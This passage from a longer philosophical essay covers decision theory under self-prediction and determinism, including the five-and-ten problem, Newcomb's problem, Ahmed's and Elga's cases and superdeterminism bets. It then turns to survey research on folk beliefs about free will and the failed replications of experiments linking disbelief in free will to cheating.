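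Liu and Price still think that while you are making up your mind, you can't also treat your choice as something to discover from evidence. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks you at breakfast whether you will have toast, and then whether you *expect* to order toast today. The second question seems only to repeat the first. Following the philosopher Richard Moran, Liu and Price compare it with being asked whether you believe it is raining, which you answer by considering the weather, not by studying yourself.

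Liu and Price are probably right that much of the dispute is verbal. But the guest could sensibly answer, "I haven't decided, though I usually give in." This is a forecast based on evidence, and she can make it while still deliberating. It doesn't answer the owner's first question, because she still has to decide whether to order toast. Liu and Price could reply that she briefly stops deliberating to make the forecast, but then the dispute is again about what counts as deliberating.

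### Five dollars or ten

Certainty about one's own choice can cause a worse problem than uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and the code of its surroundings, which give it whichever note it takes. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a sentence with *x* greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though this procedure looks safe.

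Let P be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The program finds it and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In the logic the program uses, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program can prove this too.
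5. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
6. So there is a proof of P. The program finds it and takes the $5.

The program took the $5 because it had proved that if it took the $10, it would get nothing. That "if" sentence is true, but only because the program took the $5. Its mistake was to use the sentence as a guide to what *would* happen if it took the $10. In the same logic, "if I jump off this roof, I will fly" is true of anyone who doesn't jump.

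A program that uses probabilities has a related problem. To evaluate taking the $10, it calculates how much money it can expect given that it takes the $10. The usual formula divides by the probability the program assigns to taking the $10. If that probability is zero, meaning the program is certain it won't take the $10, the formula is undefined.

Making the program slightly unsure of what it will do, for instance because a cosmic ray might disrupt its hardware, gets rid of the division by zero. It is also realistic to assume that the program can't know itself completely. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) shows that the answers may still be absurd. Suppose the program is almost certain to take the worse option, and will take the better one only if a cosmic ray hits it. It then associates the better option with being damaged, and might even pay to have itself reset if it took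 that option. A shy man reasons in much the same way if he keeps quiet at a meeting because he is sure he won't speak and thinks he would have to be drunk to do so.

Another repair makes the program occasionally act at random, so that it learns from experience what each option leads to. This works only if the program can't tell when it is about to act at random, and if it faces similar choices often enough to learn from them. Even then, it may learn the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her character extremely well. An unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished, and she could conclude that stealing is a good choice. But if she stole regularly, the interviewer would see that she was a thief and not hire her.

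*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a third repair, which is to make the program act against any proof about what it will do. If it proves that it will take the $5, it takes the $10. As long as it can't prove falsehoods, it will never find such a proof, because finding one would make the conclusion false. The argument from Löb's theorem no longer works, since a proof of P doesn't guarantee that the program takes the $5. The program is now like the contrary diner, except that the predictions it acts against are its own. It may know its whole code, but it can't prove in advance what it will choose, because it would then choose something else.

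The program could also do what McDermott's robot does and exempt its own choice from the causes in its model. It would set its choice to "$10", work out how its surroundings would respond, and find that it gets $10. Even if it had already predicted that it would take the $5, it could see that the $10 was better and take that instead. People seem to do something similar. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still sees that $5 is less money.

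They don't think this settles the matter. We can easily replace the program's choice because we look at the problem from outside and have already separated the program from everything else. A program inside the world has to work out where its choice ends and its surroundings begin. This is easy when the surroundings only pay out money, but much harder when they contain copies of the program or accurate predictions of what it will do, as in Newcomb's problem.

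## How to choose when the past or the laws may already fix the choice

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already guessed what you will do. She put the million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty.

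The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. Evidential decision theorists think you should choose the act that would be the best news about what you will get. Your choice is strong evidence of what the predictor did, so they calculate:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

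Causal decision theorists think you should look only at what your choice would bring about. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so they use the same credence *q* that it is there for both acts:

- One box: *q* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is. Causal decision theorists admit that people who take one box usually leave richer. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (Cavalcanti, 2009) quotes David Lewis's answer that "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

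The predictor doesn't have to be highly accurate. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper describe a version in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* with $50 in the open box and $1,000 or nothing in the closed one. The predictor relies on a personality test you took two days ago. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, an evidential decision theorist values taking only the closed box at $600 and taking both at $450. Cavalcanti adds that anyone can predict a computer program by running a copy with the same inputs, and thinks that a company whose program might face Newcomb's problem would want it to reason evidentially. A causal decision theorist could agree, because the company's decision about what to build affects what the predictor will do.

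The causal view is more attractive in another of Cavalcanti's examples. Fred likes smoking and knows that it doesn't cause cancer. A gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, so 20 per cent of smokers get it and only 2 per cent of non-smokers. If cancer counts as −100 and the pleasure of smoking as 1, the evidential values are −19 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, yet most people think Fred may as well smoke. Evidential decision theorists can reply that he already knows how much he wants to smoke. If the gene works through that desire, lighting a cigarette gives him no further evidence about his genes, and smoking is the better choice under both theories.

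### Suzie's two bets

Arif Ahmed devised a case that relies on determinism rather than a predictor. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of a paper he published in 2014, Suzie believes that determinism is true and that she is free. Billie offers her a choice of two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand. She raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2.

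| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie can't affect what happened in 10 million BC, and Bet 1 is better by $9 in either column, so a causal decision theorist should take Bet 1. But if Suzie raises her hand, the past and the laws didn't determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this before she chooses. To win the $10, she would have to raise her hand in a world whose past and laws determine that she lowers it. Ahmed compares Bet 1 to betting that the laws of nature will fail in the next five minutes.

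If determinism is true, nobody in Suzie's position ever loses $10, though a committed causal decision theorist could still say that her $1 loss saved her from losing $10. Ahmed reports that many thoughtful people would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem even if the predictor never made mistakes, but that everyone he asked about Suzie, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2.

He also has a version for people who reject determinism. Suppose the prizes are $3 and $1, the losses are $1 and $3, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the relevant fact about the past matches Suzie's choice. Taking her choice as evidence about the past, she should expect to lose 20 cents on average with Bet 1 and gain 20 cents with Bet 2, but Bet 1 is still better in both columns. This version is less damaging because it is very similar to Newcomb's problem, and anyone who takes both boxes there has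 already accepted such a result.

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, replied that Suzie has no real decision to make. If each state of the world she considers allows only one act, she is finding out which state is actual, not choosing. Joyce thinks ordinary choices are different. When we decide whether to carry an umbrella, we consider whether it will rain, not whether the past determines that we will carry one. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that a decision shouldn't stop being one because the person making it cares about what the past determined. Suzie doesn't know which bet she will take, and she still needs advice.

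### Ignoring prizes that would break a law

Sandgren and Williamson propose "selective causal decision theory", which has three steps:

1. For each act, cross out any outcome that you know would require a violation of the actual laws.
2. Scale up your credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the causal expected value as usual.

In their example, Simone can bet on a proposition H about the past, which she is 99 per cent confident is true. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't bet. On the ordinary causal calculation, the bet is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But she can't lawfully win the car, so the selective theory excludes that outcome. Betting is then worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0, so she should refuse. If H had no bearing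 on whether she bets, she should accept a bet with the same odds and prizes, so her belief about what the past determines changes what it is rational for her to do.

The same steps give −$1 for Suzie's Bet 1 and $1 for her Bet 2. In ordinary choices, the steps change nothing. For example, a determinist diner thinks that ordering one of the two dishes would break a law, but she doesn't know which, so she rules out neither. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time can be wrong without breaking any law, so the selective theorist still takes both boxes.

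The theory also handles a case in which the past narrows someone's options without settling her choice. Exactly one of three states is actual, and each rules out one of three acts.

| | State P (rules out act 1) | State Q (rules out act 2) | State R (rules out act 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Someone who is very confident of P might be tempted by the payoff of 100, but she can never get it. The selective theory gives act 1 a value of 0 and each of the other acts a value of 10. Joyce can't say that the agent has no decision to make, since every state leaves two acts open to her.

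It is less clear how sure someone must be that an outcome would break a law before crossing it out. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring certainty, high confidence or knowledge, and they don't choose between these. Suppose Suzie is only 99 per cent sure that the past and the laws fix her bet. If the theory requires certainty, she should go back to Bet 1, although people who take it under those conditions lose 89 cents on average. Hardly anyone is completely certain what the laws of nature are, so this version would almost never help. The other two versions apply more widely, but they need an explanation of why a small change in confidence or knowledge should reverse the advice.

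The theory may also favour taking one box in some versions of Newcomb's problem. If you knew that the predictor had correctly calculated your choice from the past and the laws, taking both boxes and finding the million would require breaking a law.

Boris Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* defends a more general rule, that we should evaluate an act by holding fixed the facts our decision doesn't causally affect and assuming that the act is compatible with them. This gives the right answer for Suzie, because Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false. But someone certain of determinism knows that only the act she will perform is compatible with the whole past and the laws. For her, assuming that taking one box is compatible with them amounts to assuming that she will take one box. Unless something limits which facts count, the rule then seems to give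 the same advice as evidential decision theory, even in Newcomb's problem.

### Elga's proof

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) shows why causal decision theory is hard to repair. He considers every theory that evaluates an act by supposing that you do it and calculating the expected value. Evidential and standard causal decision theory both do this, but they differ in how they suppose the act.

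Let D be the claim that a particular deterministic theory gives the true laws of nature. You think that D is more likely true than false. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you will raise your hand now. Elga describes two choices:

- **Betting on the laws.** You raise your hand to bet that D is true, or keep it down to bet that D is false. You care only about being right, so it seems obvious that you should raise it.
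- **Newcomb on the past.** You get $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever you do, and an extra $1,000 if you keep your hand down. You can't affect H, so a causal decision theorist keeps her hand down.

No theory of this kind can give both answers. Let *p*₁ be your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and *p*₂ your probabilities on the supposition that you keep it down. A short version of the proof is:

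1. Raising your hand is better in the first case only if *p*₁(D) > *p*₂(not D).
2. Keeping it down is better in the second case, however large the first prize and however small the extra one, only if *p*₁(H) ≤ *p*₂(H).
3. If you raise your hand and D is true, then H is true. So *p*₁(D) ≤ *p*₁(H).
4. If you keep it down and H is true, then D is false. So *p*₂(H) ≤ *p*₂(not D).
5. From 2, 3 and 4, *p*₁(D) ≤ *p*₂(not D), which contradicts 1.

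Elga finds both answers attractive, as well as the idea that we should evaluate an act by supposing that we perform it. He doesn't say which of the three to give up.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) replies that Elga wrongly assumes you use the same credences in both cases. As you make up your mind, you become more confident about what you will do, and therefore about what a good predictor predicted. In her example, you live in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. If you start out 75 per cent confident that you will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As you settle on staying, you become surer that the money is in Hoboken.

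In a second problem, a predictor put $20 in your bank account if she predicted you would stay, and $5 is waiting for you in Secaucus. Going gets you $5 more whatever she predicted, so you go, and on the way you become more confident that the $20 isn't in your account. You began both problems with the same credences but made different choices and ended with different credences. Fusco thinks a causal decision theorist can likewise raise her hand when she bets on the laws and keep it down in Newcomb on the past.

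But Elga's cases differ from the New Jersey cases, where your initial credences already support both choices. Elga's proof applies to any credences, including those you end up with. Fusco accepts that supposing an act shouldn't change your credence in something you can't affect, such as H. So *p*₁(H) equals *p*₂(H) throughout your deliberation, and by steps 3 and 4, raising your hand is never better than keeping it down when you bet on the laws. It therefore seems that you have to change what you hold fixed as well as your credences.

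Elga considers whether you might hold the laws fixed when you bet on the laws, and the past fixed when your prize depends on the past. He points out that it is hard to say what you should do when a choice involves both.

### Betting against quantum mechanics

Superdeterminism creates a related problem. Cavalcanti describes a game in which Alice has a long row of boxes in Amsterdam and Charlie has a matching row in Brisbane. Each presses a red or green button on every box, and each box releases a marble marked +1 or −1. A game-show host then calculates S, the quantity in Bell's theorem. Alice can take $1,000 and leave, or play for $1,000,000, which she wins if S is above 2.8. Almost everyone who plays wins. The host explains that a mechanism inside the boxes somehow predicted which buttons people would press and numbered the marbles accordingly. A laboratory could run the same game with entangled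 particles, for which quantum mechanics predicts that S will be about 2.83.

Suppose Alice is a causal decision theorist and believes the host. The marks are already on the marbles and her choices can't change them, so she calculates S using the same mixture of marbles for every combination of buttons. That gives at most 2, so she takes the $1,000. An evidential decision theorist treats her own choices as evidence about the marbles, expects S to be about 2.83, and plays.

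Cavalcanti argues that even a little credence in superdeterminism causes trouble. If Alice's credence in it is ε, and she otherwise accepts the quantum predictions, then the value of S that she should use in her decisions is at most

2ε + 2√2(1 − ε).

At a credence of 1 per cent, this is about 2.820, slightly below the quantum value of 2.828. More experiments won't remove the difference, because superdeterminism is meant to predict the same results as quantum mechanics. Cavalcanti concludes that if the host set the winning mark between the two values, Alice would refuse to play.

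This conclusion doesn't follow for an all-or-nothing prize. If superdeterminism is false, S will be about 2.828 and Alice will win, so by her own reasoning she has a 99 per cent chance of winning. Playing is worth $990,000 to her, so she should play. The problem does arise if the prize depends on the size of S. Suppose a ticket costs $2,825 and pays $1,000 times S. Alice values it at no more than $2,820, so she declines it and would even sell such tickets at that price, although she expects buyers to receive about $2,828. At a credence of one in ten thousand, she undervalues the ticket by only about eight cents. So a small credence in superdeterminism does lead her to bet against quantum mechanics, but it costs her little unless she bets often or for high stakes.

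Cavalcanti argues that even if superdeterminism is very unlikely, we can't ignore it as we can the hypothesis that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. The tea hypothesis, he says, is canceled out by the equally silly one that *not* drinking the tea will destroy the universe, and there are better reasons to take superdeterminism seriously.

Ahmed and Caulton make a similar argument in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (2014). Of eight hypotheses about the experiments, they find that three bring causal decision theory into conflict with the measured results, and that any credence in one of the three is enough to create a conflict. They exempt the many-worlds interpretation. Their experiment uses two devices with three settings each. The devices always agree at the same setting, but only 25 per cent of the time at different settings. Suppose each pair of particles carries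 a shared list of three yes-or-no answers, one for each setting. At least two of the answers must be the same, so if the lists don't depend on the settings, the devices should agree at least a third of the time at different settings. A causal decision theorist who thinks the lists are already fixed would therefore bet on agreement too often.

Koberinski and colleagues reply that causal decision theorists should use the probabilities that quantum theory gives and experiments confirm. In their view, causal decision theory is about how outcomes depend on acts, and this dependence doesn't have to be causal in any deep sense. They also argue that Ahmed and Caulton assume too much by requiring a causal decision theorist to treat the distant results as independent of each other, even under hypotheses on which they are not. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likewise objects that Ahmed's assumptions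 about chance are the ones Bell refuted.

This reply is good for people who think quantum correlations have no causal explanation, but weaker for superdeterminists, who explain the results by a correlation between hidden properties and measurement settings. If Alice may use that correlation in her decision, she needs a reason not to use the correlation between her choice and the contents of the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

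Selective causal decision theory might give her one in some cases. If the laws exclude certain combinations of settings and hidden properties, as in the model with four lists, she can cross them out. But if the correlation comes from a special beginning of the universe or from luck, the laws alone don't exclude any combination, and she again faces something like Newcomb's problem.

### "What if I did otherwise?"

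To work out what would have happened if a diner had ordered something else, Lewis would keep almost all of the past and allow a tiny violation of the laws, as in his reply to the consequence argument. Cian Dorr would keep the laws and allow the past to have been slightly different all the way back. Schwarz points out in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that causal decision theorists who follow Dorr can agree with Ahmed about the bets. If Suzie had raised her hand, the distant past would have been one that led her to raise it, and she would have lost $1. But these theorists must accept that the distant past depends, in this sense, on what people do now. They would also raise their hands in the case called "Newcomb on the past".

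*Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) develops an account of "if" sentences that keeps both the laws and the initial conditions of the universe. But under determinism, no complete possible world has the same laws, the same beginning and a different choice, so the account can't rely on the diner imagining one.

Which of them is right doesn't affect how the diner should choose lunch. The menu, the prices and her nut allergy would have been the same either way, and she should hold those facts fixed. She can leave the position of every particle open, as McCarthy's agents do when they compare approximate situations. A problem arises only when she cares about a detail that, together with the laws, rules out one of her acts. She shouldn't hold that detail fixed when she imagines doing the act. Suzie shouldn't imagine a situation in which she raises her hand and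 P is true, and Simone shouldn't imagine one in which she bets and H is true.

This rule doesn't solve Newcomb's problem when the predictor can make mistakes, because the million could be in the closed box whether you take one box or both. You then have to decide whether to treat your choice as evidence about something it can't affect, and you would have to decide that in an indeterministic world too.

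## What people believe about free will and what the belief does

Smilansky's illusionism depends on the factual claims that most people believe in libertarian free will and that losing this belief would do harm. Philosophers used to rely on their own impressions of what most people believe. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* points out that both sides of the free will debate claimed common sense supported them, although there were hardly any data.

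### Jeremy and Bill

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, asked students to imagine a supercomputer that can deduce the future from the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before a man called Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at a particular time, and he does. Seventy-six per cent of the students said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. In other versions Jeremy saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging, and most students again said that he acts freely.

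This suggests that most people are compatibilists and have no libertarian illusion to lose. But Why Evolution Is True's *Another paper on folk intuitions about free will* (2014) proposes instead that the students believed in libertarian free will all along and hadn't taken in the story's determinism. That would be an easy mistake, since the story is mostly about prediction, and we often predict what our friends will do without thinking they have no alternative.

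In 2007, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described the determinism more directly. In their Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. In Universe B, they cause everything except human decisions. About 90 per cent of participants said our universe is more like B. Some participants then read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and kills his wife and children to be with his secretary. According to the philosopher Scott Kimbrough, 72 per cent of them said Bill is fully morally responsible. Others had to say whether *anyone* in Universe A can be fully morally responsible, and 86 per cent said no.

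These answers are inconsistent. If the two groups were alike, at least 58 per cent of people would say both that Bill is fully responsible and that no one in his universe could be. Knobe explains that he and Nichols designed the questions to test whether abstract reasoning leads people to incompatibilism while anger at a terrible crime leads them away from it. Emotion may partly explain the inconsistency, but it can't easily explain why students thought that Jeremy goes jogging of his own free will.

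Smilansky can point out that nearly everyone thinks human decisions aren't completely caused, which is at least part of what libertarians believe. But a person can believe this without relying on it when she blames someone. Most people didn't need indeterminism to hold Bill responsible, and the question about him is much closer to what a juror has to decide than the question about everyone in Universe A.

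### Would thinking make no difference?

Some people who say that determinism rules out free will may have misunderstood determinism. In *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, Nahmias argues that people feel threatened by reductionism, the idea that our thoughts and desires are really just brain chemistry, rather than by determinism. In later studies, he and Dylan Murray asked people who had read about a deterministic universe whether what a person there wants, believes and decides affects what she does. Many said no, and these people were much more likely to deny that anyone there is free or responsible. Most of those who understood that decisions still have an effect thought that people could be free.

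Anyone who thinks that decisions would have no effect if determinism were true is making the mistake in the lazy argument. If this mistake explains most incompatibilist answers, then people would still have much of what they fear losing to determinism.

Other studies suggest that the confusion is less simple. The Experimental Philosophy Blog reports that people expect a computer to work normally in a deterministic universe but expect human action to break down. They also think that someone there could crave ice cream and buy some, but couldn't crave it and resist. The blog interprets this as an extreme form of incompatibilism, in which even ordinary human agency requires undetermined choices. The computer result is a good reason to take this interpretation seriously, because people who thought determinism stops any inner state from having effects should expect the computer to fail too.

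Even so, determinism doesn't favour giving in over resisting. A man might leave the ice cream in the shop because he remembers what his doctor said, and the past and the laws of nature could determine that as easily as his buying it. So whichever interpretation is right, many people seem to expect determinism to do more damage than it would. They might react badly if a scientist told them determinism is true, as Smilansky fears, but a better explanation of it might help them more than silence would.

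Most of the early participants were American students. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues put the abstract question to students in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia. In all four places, most said that our universe isn't deterministic and that nobody in a deterministic one could be fully responsible. The researchers avoided stories about murder and robbery because strong feelings might bias the answers, as they explain in a passage reprinted in Why Evolution Is True's *Does the average person believe in determinism, free will, and moral responsibility?* (2014). The agreement between countries is impressive, but it concerns only the abstract question. Told about Bill, people in the other countries might hold him responsible despite determinism, as Americans do. Lam and Yeung (2025), in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, reviewed 36 studies of what ordinary people mean by free will,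 with 10,176 participants from places that also include Singapore, Turkey and Germany.

### The cheating experiments

The best-known evidence that losing belief in free will does harm comes from two experiments by Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*. In Experiment 1, 30 undergraduates read one of two passages by the Nobel laureate Francis Crick. Half read his claim that most scientists now consider free will an illusion, and the rest read a passage about consciousness that didn't mention free will.

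The students then had to solve 20 arithmetic problems in their heads. The experimenter told them that, because of a fault in the program, the answer to each problem would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. The experimenter also said that nobody would know whether they had pressed it, but the computer counted the key presses. Students who had read the attack on free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with just under 10 times for the others. The difference was 0.88 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large.

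In this experiment, students counted as cheating if they did nothing, so Crick's passage might have made them passive rather than dishonest. Vohs and Schooler therefore made cheating more deliberate in Experiment 2, which had 122 participants in five groups. Three groups spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements. One group read statements against free will ("Ultimately, we are biological computers"), another read statements in favour of it, and the third read neutral facts, for example that sugar cane and sugar beets grow in 112 countries. All three groups then worked on 15 problems from a graduate entrance test, at a dollar for each correct answer. The experimenter pretended to remember a meeting and told them to mark their own work, shred it and take their money from an envelope. The other two groups couldn't cheat, because the experimenter marked their answers.

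Students who had read the statements against free will took more money than the other four groups. The statements in favour of free will had no effect on the amount taken. But Vohs and Schooler knew only the total taken in each session, so one or two people could have done most of the cheating. Their later correction to the statistics for this experiment also weakened the evidence. The overall test for differences among the five groups now just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.068), though the comparison between the students who read the statements against free will and the other groups still meets it (p = 0.01).

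Besides a description of determinism, participants also read that free will is an illusion, which a compatibilist would deny, and that they are a kind of machine, which is the idea that Nahmias thinks frightens people. None of them read that people lack libertarian free will but still control their actions in ways that matter, which is closer to what Smilansky himself believes.

### Aggression, helping and punishment

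Many psychologists borrowed these texts. Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had read statements against free will were less willing to help others and more aggressive. The researchers measured aggression by how much hot sauce participants served to someone who disliked spicy food. Other researchers found more prejudice, less cooperation and less gratitude. In 2014 Azim Shariff and colleagues reported that people became less keen on retributive punishment, an effect that free will sceptics would welcome.

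Some philosophers considered the bad news settled enough to need a remedy. In *Determinism, Alief, and Observer-Dependent Freedom*, Scherbart (2013) proposed strengthening people's "alief" in free will. An alief is an automatic attitude that can differ from what a person believes. Scherbart's suggested methods include inspiring films, memories and talking to oneself.

### The replications

Early attempts to repeat the cheating result failed. Zwaan (2013) repeated Experiment 1 online with about 150 Americans whose average age was 33, and found no effect on their beliefs or cheating. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 published psychology studies, also failed to reproduce it.

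Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, tested whether the replication had failed because Crick's passage was too hard to follow or the questionnaire about free will was too unreliable. Some of the 621 participants followed the procedure of the failed replication, and others read an easier text and completed a better questionnaire. The improvements made no difference. Over both versions, the texts didn't measurably change belief in free will, and the difference in cheating was 0.076 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.082 to 0.22. Even the top of that range is a quarter of the original effect.

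Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, ran five online studies, with 162, 283, 268, 804 and 982 participants. In the first three, neither Crick's passage nor the 15 statements weakened belief in free will. In the two largest, the statements weakened it, but only by 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations on the main questionnaire. The difference was larger on a simpler measure in the fourth study, where participants rated "I have free will" from 0 to 100. The average was 73 among those who had read the statements against free will and 83 among the rest.

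Three of the five studies also gave people a chance to cheat. Participants took a 15-question test on paper, saw the correct answers and reported their own scores, and the ten highest scorers each got a $10 bonus. People who had read material against free will didn't report significantly higher scores in any of the three studies. In the largest, those whose belief in free will had weakened reported an average of 9.9 correct answers, and the others reported 10.1. The incentive differed from the one in the original study, where each extra answer claimed earned a guaranteed dollar, but this difference doesn't explain why Buttrick and colleagues also found no effect.

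Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) also found that threatening people's belief in free will had no effect on cheating, blame or punishment. *The impact of free will beliefs on implicit learning* tested whether doubting free will could help people pick up hidden patterns faster by making them rely more on automatic processes. Participants' belief in free will fell, but their learning didn't change.

### What 145 experiments add up to

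*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Schooler, who had helped start this research, was on the team. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. A plus sign means people who had read or watched something against free will scored higher.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | After correcting for small-study bias |
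|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | +0.17 | +0.06 to +0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour (including cheating) | 23 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating alone | 8 | +0.39, not significant | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | +0.26, not significant | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15, not significant | 0 |

So the texts do change what people say they believe, but not by much. An effect of 0.29 means that the average person who has read one reports a weaker belief in free will than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. If the texts had no effect, that figure would be 50 per cent.

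Correcting for publication bias matters most for antisocial behaviour. A small experiment reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large effect, and journals prefer significant results, so published small studies tend to exaggerate effects. Genschow and colleagues found large effects in small samples and almost none in large ones. From this pattern, they estimated that a study with no sampling error would find zero effect. Published experiments on antisocial behaviour had an average effect of 0.50, compared with 0.15 for unpublished ones, although that difference could be due to chance.

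Such corrections can go too far, especially when there are as few studies as there are on cheating. Genschow and colleagues also used a different method, which examines how the significant results are distributed. It gave weak evidence that at least one of the effects was real, but only when the most significant result was included. They conclude that there isn't enough evidence for effects on behaviour, not that there are no effects. *The role of free will beliefs in social behavior* (St Quinton, Trafimow and Genschow, 2023) similarly describes the findings as relatively small and inconsistent.

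### What a single session cannot show

These results are strong evidence against the claim that reading a page or two against free will makes people cheat. They are much less informative about whether believing in free will affects behavior, because the texts hardly change that belief.

Suppose belief in free will affects cheating a fair amount, so that people whose belief is one standard deviation weaker cheat 0.3 standard deviations more. A text that weakens the belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then increase cheating by only about 0.09 standard deviations. An experimenter would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase. The largest study by Nadelhoffer and colleagues had 491 people in each group, and its text shifted the main measure of belief only half as far.

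The change in belief may last less than an hour. It was 0.38 when experiments measured belief straight after the text and 0.21 when participants did another task first. The texts also made people believe less in a soul or mind separate from the body and more in fate, so if their behaviour had changed, we wouldn't know which belief was responsible. The questionnaires include items such as "People have complete free will", which a compatibilist could accept. Someone who scores lower may have stopped believing in libertarian free will or come to think that her decisions make no difference.

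A bigger problem is that Smilansky and the sceptics disagree about what would happen to a whole society over many years. A student who doubts free will for half an hour still has the conscience she grew up with, and she returns to a world where people blame cheats. If parents, teachers and courts all gave up the idea of desert, honesty might slowly decline. People might also find other reasons to be honest, as they may have done when they stopped believing in hell. Genschow and colleagues suggest testing repeated exposure, which would be an improvement, but several weeks of reading still wouldn't show what happens over a generation.

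Surveys can study beliefs that people have held for years. In these surveys, people who believe more strongly in free will tend to be more retributive and more satisfied with their jobs. But they are also more likely to be religious, to be conservative and to think that people generally get what they deserve, any of which could explain why they favour harsher punishment.

### Smilansky's fears and the sceptics' hopes

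Smilansky was making his predictions long before 2008, so they never depended on the cheating experiments. Hardly any of these experiments bear on his main fears, such as his fear about protecting the innocent. But he has lost the only striking evidence that doubting free will corrupts people, and nobody has tested his prediction about society.

The experiments also weaken the case for Smilansky's advice to keep quiet. If people's belief in free will barely moves when a Nobel Prize winner tells them it is an illusion, an author who says so in public is unlikely to change it much. Smilansky could answer that a culture can change even if no single book changes it. That may be true, but it gives a philosophy teacher little reason to avoid the subject in any one class.

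The results don't vindicate the sceptics either. Pereboom and Caruso hope that a society without belief in desert would punish less harshly, and Shariff's findings seemed to support them. But the effect didn't hold up when Genschow and colleagues combined the experiments on punishment. They also describe a study in which reading a text against free will weakened professional judges' belief in it but didn't change their judgements. Judges have to follow sentencing law whatever they think about desert, so a sceptic who wants shorter sentences may do better to argue for changing the law.

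Belief in free will might also be useful even if it doesn't make anyone behave better. Krueger, who rejects libertarian free will, reports that people are more likely to trust a partner who believes in free will, and more willing to play a game in which they depend on that partner. This could help people cooperate. But it isn't clear whether believers plan to repay the trust or exploit it, and if they are no more honest than anyone else, the trust is misplaced.
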